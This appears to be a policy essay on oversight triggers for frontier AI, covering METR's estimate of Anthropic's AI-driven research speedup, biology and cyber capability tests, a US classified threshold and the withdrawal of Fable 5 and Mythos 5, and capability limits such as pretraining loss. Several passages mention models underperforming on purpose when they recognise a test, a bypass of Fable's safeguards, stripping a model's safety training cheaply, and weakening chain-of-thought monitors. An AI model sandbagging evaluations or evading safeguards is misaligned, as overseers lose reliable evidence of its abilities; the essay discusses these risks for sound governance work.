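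METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and checkable answers. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa adds that the team was not unanimous. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

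The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit about equally well. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

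The case that progress has sped up depends heavily on models that the public has never seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the figure was about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to 1.9 when more recent internal models were added. With public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then continued at its old pace. The internal models are evidence against that account, but they are compatible with a jump followed by faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart on the forum LessWrong and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the points well.

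METR also relied on evidence other than the index, but readers cannot see what it was. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of monitoring it, but the public has to take the central conclusion largely on trust.

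METR disclosed other limits. It did not test the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

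### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but much less sure about other possible causes, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

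Factors other than AI probably mattered more when the acceleration began, in late 2025. One candidate is better training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Davidson also thinks some of the recent speedup happened because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

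The 80% guess matters because of Anthropic's second condition. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling, its own contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also derive 1.7 from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, for the reasons in the bottleneck example. METR's central estimate meets the threshold if one reads the policy as requiring only that capabilities advance twice as fast, with AI as a plausible cause, but it falls short if AI has to account for the whole doubling by itself. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already met the threshold. However, in April 2026 Anthropic had described its test as an "AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace, which sounds more like the stricter reading.

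The estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time. If the company's fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, an index estimate of 1.9 becomes 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, which is well below the threshold even though the test scores are unchanged.

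A regulator could avoid the attribution problem by dropping the second condition and counting all acceleration. An overseer with half as much time to react has the same problem whether the lab got faster through AI or by buying chips. Kwa gives an example of what the narrower test leaves out. If a lab's computing grew eightfold over two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times as productive, its research would go about five times as fast, even though AI's own contribution had only just reached a factor of 2. One reason to keep the condition is that AI-driven acceleration can lead to more acceleration, while growth from chips is limited by how many the lab can buy. I expect most legislators would care more about the total and would have the developer report the cause.

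### Using acceleration as a trigger

Acceleration can be measured earlier than economic value. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so a model counted even if nobody outside the company ever bought it. Measuring acceleration also gives some warning of what may come next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human researchers working without AI. Davidson is more cautious about what would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

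The warning is shorter than it looks, though, because a change in the rate of progress shows up only after several models. On the chart that dprkay redrew, Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Three months after such a change, the new trend would be about 3.5 points above the old one, roughly twice the gap between pairs of models that dprkay takes to be earlier and later versions of the same system. Publication adds to the delay. METR's finding about the models of July 15 appeared 16 weeks later, and at double speed, 16 weeks of progress equals more than seven months at the old rate.

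Some dangerous developers would never trigger the measure. A new lab has no earlier rate of progress to compare with, and a model that redesigns viral proteins could be deadly without helping anyone build better AI. The measure can also give false alarms, since a lab that is catching up by training on a stronger model's outputs may improve very quickly even if AI did none of its research. Acceleration is therefore better suited to raising the duties of leading developers than to deciding which developers a law should cover.

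Those developers would also supply nearly all of the data, and they have mixed incentives. A company selling shares may want to convince investors that AI has transformed its research and also convince a regulator that the speedup is only 1.97. Confidential reporting would help more than publication. California's legislature could add the underlying measurements to the internal-use reports that SB 53 already requires, without revealing them to competitors. Mowshowitz instead favors having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

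Even with all the data, a threshold of exactly 2 would be hard to apply. A rough calculation from METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives about a 40% chance that the true increase in the index's growth rate exceeds 2, leaving aside doubts about the baseline and the cause. Legislators would have to decide who benefits from that uncertainty. If duties began once a developer could no longer show that its acceleration was below 2, Anthropic would already have them. If they began only when the whole interval was above 2, the lower end would still have to rise from 1.5, and at the present pace Anthropic's models would make two years of progress at the old rate for every year the regulator waited. The second, more lenient rule might be tolerable for a duty as drastic as halting development. For lighter duties, such as tighter security and more frequent reports, a false alarm does little harm, so the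 burden of proof should fall on the developer.

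## Tests for dangerous capabilities

A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon might never show up in revenue, layoffs or the speed of AI research. Testers can look for it directly with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can give serious help with a specific catastrophic harm. The leading developers already tie their safeguards to these evaluations, and in June 2026 the US government ordered its own classified evaluation.

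### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and automated research. Each threshold starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what currently stops them.

In biology, the concern is novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in the subject, most of whom are held back by a lack of expertise. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Keeping the baseline fixed at 2021 matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, every step might look small and no model would ever reach High.

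Cybersecurity already has many capable attackers, and their main limit is skilled labor. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to attacking on a larger scale. It could do this by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for important software flaws and ways to exploit them.

| Step | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice makes a known biological or chemical agent | Attackers run far more operations than their skilled staff could |
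| Test | Questions about laboratory problems; experts probing the model; trials with volunteers | Hacking puzzles; known flaws in real software; simulated networks |
| Score | Share of correct answers; how much better volunteers do with the model | Share of puzzles and attacks that succeed |
| Judgment | Would the help carry over to a real novice in a real laboratory? | Would the skill carry over to defended targets? |
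| Safeguard | Block and monitor dangerous requests; protect the model from theft | Monitor for attacks; reserve the riskiest functions for verified security professionals |

Most of the difficulty is in judging what the test results show. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. For cybersecurity, OpenAI treats strong results on all three kinds of test as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests leave out some of the complications of real networks. An accountant can check whether a company has passed a revenue threshold, but OpenAI's threshold is a claim about what would happen in the world, and a test score is only evidence for or against that claim.

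### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but failures prove much less. Suppose a model can break into a certain simulated network on 2% of its attempts. Testers who let it try ten times will see nothing but failures about 82% of the time (0.98^10). An attacker who can afford 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. If a model fails n times out of n, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above

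1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts that is 26%, and for a hundred it is 3%.

More attempts reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the testers used poor instructions or the wrong tools. To rule a capability out, a developer also has to argue that its testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would. With early models, developers could make an easier argument, since a model that fails at basic laboratory questions is unlikely to be much help with harder ones. They can no longer make that argument once models pass the basic tests.

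Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%.

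Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections as a provisional precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. The protections included filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity in February 2026, when it treated a model as High in that area for the first time. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which was built for programming. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Seven months later GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical", the next level up, so if OpenAI had spent half a year determining whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High, it would have had the answer at about the time a newer model made it irrelevant.

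Acting on doubt makes sense when one mistake would cost far more than the other. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a developer $20 million, while omitting necessary ones would lead to a $1 billion disaster, the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The safeguards are worth their price if the chance that they are needed exceeds 2%. A rule that halts development would need stronger grounds, since few developers could prove that their models lack a dangerous skill.

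### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, not just plan it. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble part of the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the other 76 access to only the internet. They fixed their main analysis in advance.

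Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the group without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but even the largest gap, 69% against 55% in growing cells, could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

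The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It does not rule out a worrying effect, because the interval runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Active Site's trial was already unusually large for its kind.

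AI models look more dangerous on written tests than in laboratory trials. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's planning trial also found a larger benefit from AI than Active Site's laboratory trial did, although the tasks were different. The most likely explanation is that much of what beginners lack is manual skill and practice, which a chatbot can't provide.

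A regulator therefore faces a trade-off much like the one with employment data. Written tests take only days but may overstate the danger. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but Active Site's results came out about six months after the work ended, by which time developers had released better models.

### A British test of network attacks

Cyber evaluations are faster because the whole test can run on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model. One part used hacking puzzles in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

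The other part was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts show that Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended network, though its true success rate is very uncertain (anywhere from about 7% to 65%). The institute was cautious about generalizing from this result, because its network had no human defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether the model could take over a well-defended network. OpenAI's High threshold refers to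 "reasonably hardened" targets, so this result alone would not establish whether a model had met that part of the definition.

### What the tests can miss

Testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause in AI development for this reason, and prefers training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a danger that testing models one at a time would miss. A developer might have a very capable agent that lacks unpublished, dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has it. The two together could be a serious risk even if each looked acceptable alone.

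The point about unknown dangers is correct, but a compute limit doesn't detect them either. It covers every large model, whatever its capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues would themselves use broad capability tests to lower the compute limit as training becomes more efficient.

Results also depend on how much effort testers put in. Earlier in 2026 the British institute reported that models got up to 59% further through its simulated attacks when allowed to process 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million. The extra tokens cost money but required no special skill from the operator. A developer could therefore lower its score by spending less on testing, so a legal rule would have to specify the budget and tools, as with tests of paid work. Models may also recognize that they are being tested or underperform for other reasons, which makes low scores less reliable than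 high ones.

Critics also complain that tests soon become too easy for new models. The expert puzzles went from impossible to mostly solved in a year. This is a bigger problem for ranking models than for triggering oversight, because a test that every new model passes can still show that each has crossed a threshold. But a regulator can no longer use it to identify which models are safe enough to exempt, or which have reached a higher level. Harder replacements cost more, and for biology they may require more laboratory trials.

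Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that other people can retrain a downloadable model, combine it with other models or give it new tools, and that nobody tests most of the resulting versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models using less than $200 of computing. A test of a downloadable model should therefore measure what it can do with its safeguards removed and good tools attached, since its refusals at release are almost no evidence of that.

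Finally, the company that wants to sell the model usually runs and interprets the tests. Toh and Jain would give the decision to an independent body, because self-assessment lacks outside verification and legislators' fixed thresholds are slow and coarse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside auditors with secure access to confidential information, and define four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is technically or organizationally feasible yet. Outside auditing would help now, but it would not soon remove the need to trust developers.

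### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise an objection that would apply even if the tests were excellent. They argue that the main purpose of regulating frontier AI at this stage is to learn, so that the public and the government can understand dangerous properties before they appear and recognize them when they do. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to determine and may not even be settled.

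If a law covers only developers whose models have dangerous capabilities, a developer that looks for such capabilities and finds one takes on new legal duties, which it could have avoided by not looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives "quite perverse", because the law would discourage companies from investigating, analyzing and disclosing the very capabilities it is meant to reveal. This would be especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for most of its knowledge of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this dependence to last even with strong regulation and many more outside auditors. They think a law's coverage should not depend on a question that the law is supposed to help answer.

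To see how strong the incentive could be, suppose a test costs $5 million, the safeguards that follow a bad result cost $100 million, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad result. Assume the test is always accurate.

| Rule | Cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards apply only if a test finds the capability | $0 | $5 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $35 million |
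| Safeguards apply unless a test rules the capability out | $100 million | $35 million |

A developer that cares only about money would not test under the first rule, but would under the second, where testing saves it $65 million on average. Real developers have other reasons to test, such as lawsuits, reputation and concern about the outcome, and several tested their models extensively before any law required it. But a law should not depend on those reasons continuing to hold at every company, especially when the law itself makes a bad test result more expensive for the developer.

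Legislators could answer the objection by making the tests compulsory, so that a developer could not avoid oversight by not testing. The law would still need another criterion, such as training compute or research spending, to determine who must test. Developers would also still gain by testing badly. The second rule in the table has the same weakness, because it rewards a developer for a test that finds nothing.

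Outside evaluators address that weakness, provided the developer cannot pick the most lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues would bar companies from shopping for favorable auditors, make auditors disclose financial ties, and look for ways to pay them that do not depend on the company under review.

Lawmakers can also impose some duties on the developer regardless of the test results. If a company already has to protect its models from theft, report incidents and shield whistleblowers, a bad result adds less to its costs, so it has less reason to avoid one. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar suggestion, that a covered developer might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and which tests it had used.

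With these additions, their objection is still decisive against using capability tests to choose which companies a law covers. It is much weaker against using tests to decide what a company must do once the law covers it for some other reason. They allow for this in a footnote, where they accept that a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if lawmakers wrote and applied it cautiously.

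### A classified threshold in Washington

The US government adopted a capability threshold in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

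The steps that follow designation are voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit. The order covers only one of the dangers in California's definition, so a model that was expert in pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

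An order based on measuring a dangerous skill is better targeted than President Biden's 2023 order, which based its reporting duties on training compute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the new benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models, and one that could later support a mandatory system.

The secrecy is harder to defend, because the government could publish the standard and keep only the test questions secret, as examiners do. Publishing the questions would help developers train their models to them and might teach attackers something. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks for unclassified statements of the kinds of capability that count, the evidence required and the process by which the NSA's director decides. It argues that a developer should be able to predict before a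 training run ends whether its model will face review. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says that most staff at AI labs have no security clearance, so the people building a model may not be allowed to know the rule that covers it.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

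### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, and seven weeks before its threshold was due, the government forced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market by other means. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

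| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals; Anthropic turns both models off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5 |

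The department used export-control law, which lets it notify a company by letter that exporting a particular item requires a license. The order extended to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by blocking access for everyone.

The government published no criterion for the decision. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But Commerce restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay questions whether letting someone send prompts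 to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model.

The reason emerged from the two sides' public statements. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's case as presented by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief. According to Sacks, the bypass made a cyber weapon workable, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

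Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which mostly meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. After testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had much to gain from this finding, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

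None of the obvious criteria fits the facts well. If the test was the underlying model's hacking ability, nothing relevant changed on June 12, because US officials had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If the test was whether a bypass could produce working attack code, it would also have covered models that stayed on sale, according to Anthropic's evidence. The most sensible criterion combines the two, so that the government acts when someone bypasses the safeguards of a model with unusually dangerous skills. Even then, the bypass should matter only if it gives access to those skills, and Anthropic maintains that this one did not.

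The government's standard for ending the ban is just as unclear. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, it is hard to see what flaw in them justified a worldwide withdrawal in June.

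Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the charge that the administration had created an arbitrary, after-the-fact system. Critics also suspect a political motive, because Anthropic and the Defense Department had been in a bitter dispute since early in the year. Without a published criterion, outsiders have no good way to tell a justified emergency measure from retaliation. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that this decision may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

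On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without a letter of its own. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. No public document explains what OpenAI had to show about GPT-5.6 in those 12 days.

Anthropic conceded after the ban that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first, because weaker models could already do the same things. The draft is a reasonable start, but it has no published score yet at which a government should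 step in, and the companies writing it make the models a government might withdraw.

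## General capability scores as limits

A dangerous-capability test can find only the dangers its designers thought of. A score for a model's overall ability might give some warning of the others. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers use such a score to limit how capable their models become. Anthropic, which also favors pacing AI development, disputed OpenAI's choice of score 12 days later.

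The three main candidates for a general capability limit are time horizons, which express a model's ability as an amount of human working time; capability indices, which combine results from many benchmarks; and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure loss partway through training, but the other two measures need a model that can already carry out tasks.

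### Time horizon

METR calculates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and having the model attempt the same tasks. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people need, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model's chance of success is

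p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the human working time and h is the horizon. If h is eight hours, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A rule that required 80% success would give the same model a horizon of only two hours, so legislators would have to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours. These are human hours, and the model itself might finish in minutes.

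By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only estimated how long humans would take. METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated even an expanded set of tasks.

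METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. The resulting November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

A score that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so a limit of 100 hours would be less than seven months away. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. If that much uncertainty remained, a regulator's estimate of when a model crossed the limit could span about 13 months.

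Measurement also takes more work as horizons grow. Timing three people on each of 100 27-hour tasks would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Some valuable work has no answer that a computer can check, so METR's staff had to judge it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon does not apply to every kind of work that takes a person 27 hours.

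Equal multiples of the time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Limits set at every doubling of the horizon would therefore be unevenly spaced in ability.

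Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a broader doubt by comparing forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, but it is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as the length of job one could safely hand over to an AI.

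### One score from many benchmarks

Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale covering about 200 models. Epoch AI publishes an index based on this method.

The method gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In a simple version, the expected score is

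1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. An older model that took only the easy benchmark scored 73%, so its capability is 140. A newer model that took only the hard one scored 50%, so its capability is 150. The two models can be compared even though they never took the same test. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and it can estimate the gap between the two benchmarks' difficulties only if some models took both.

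The index costs little to produce because it reuses existing results, and researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. It might also help detect sudden changes in the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of that pace within two to three months.

The score is imprecise, though. Epoch AI rated Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model had passed a limit of 155. Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it much elsewhere. Epoch AI's evidence that progress had accelerated came mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

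Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, which METR used to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. In December 2026, Anthropic published scores for models it had never released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that an internal model from November scored 186.3, while Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4.

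### Pretraining loss

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as its developer wants. Pretraining loss measures only how well the first stage went.

Developers calculate the loss by running the model on text it has not seen and recording the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For example, a model might give three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 1, 2 and 3, and the average is 2.

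Perplexity converts this average back from a logarithm. Here it is 2², or 4, so the model's predictions were as uncertain on average as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this simple process is the main source of the intelligence in modern AI. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own scores for the first time. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. (These figures are log-perplexities, which is another name for loss.)

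Pretraining loss has fallen unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced this pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

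Loss has practical advantages as a trigger. It can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer could stop before the stage in which a model learns to act on its own. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which training compute does not. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the state AI safety laws begin to apply.

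### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki's essay, published on November 22, proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Pachocki expects these monitors to work less well as models improve.

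Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their post has two principles. First, developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

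The proposal lacks most of what a working trigger needs, including a figure for the first limit, a body to check compliance and a penalty for breaking the commitment. Pachocki comes closest to giving a figure when he predicts that new and transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI had an internal model at 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model, so developers would have very little time to agree on a limit at that level.

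A limit on finished models would also not restrict research. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), warns that a lab waiting at the limit would keep finding better training methods. Capabilities could then jump once the lab resumed or someone stole the methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. This is a serious objection to any limit on model scores, because a pause only helps if developers spend it on understanding their models.

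### Kaplan's case against loss

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomes OpenAI's data and considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. However, he objects to basing a limit on loss.

The clearest one is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index. 机器之心 gives the figures:

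| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

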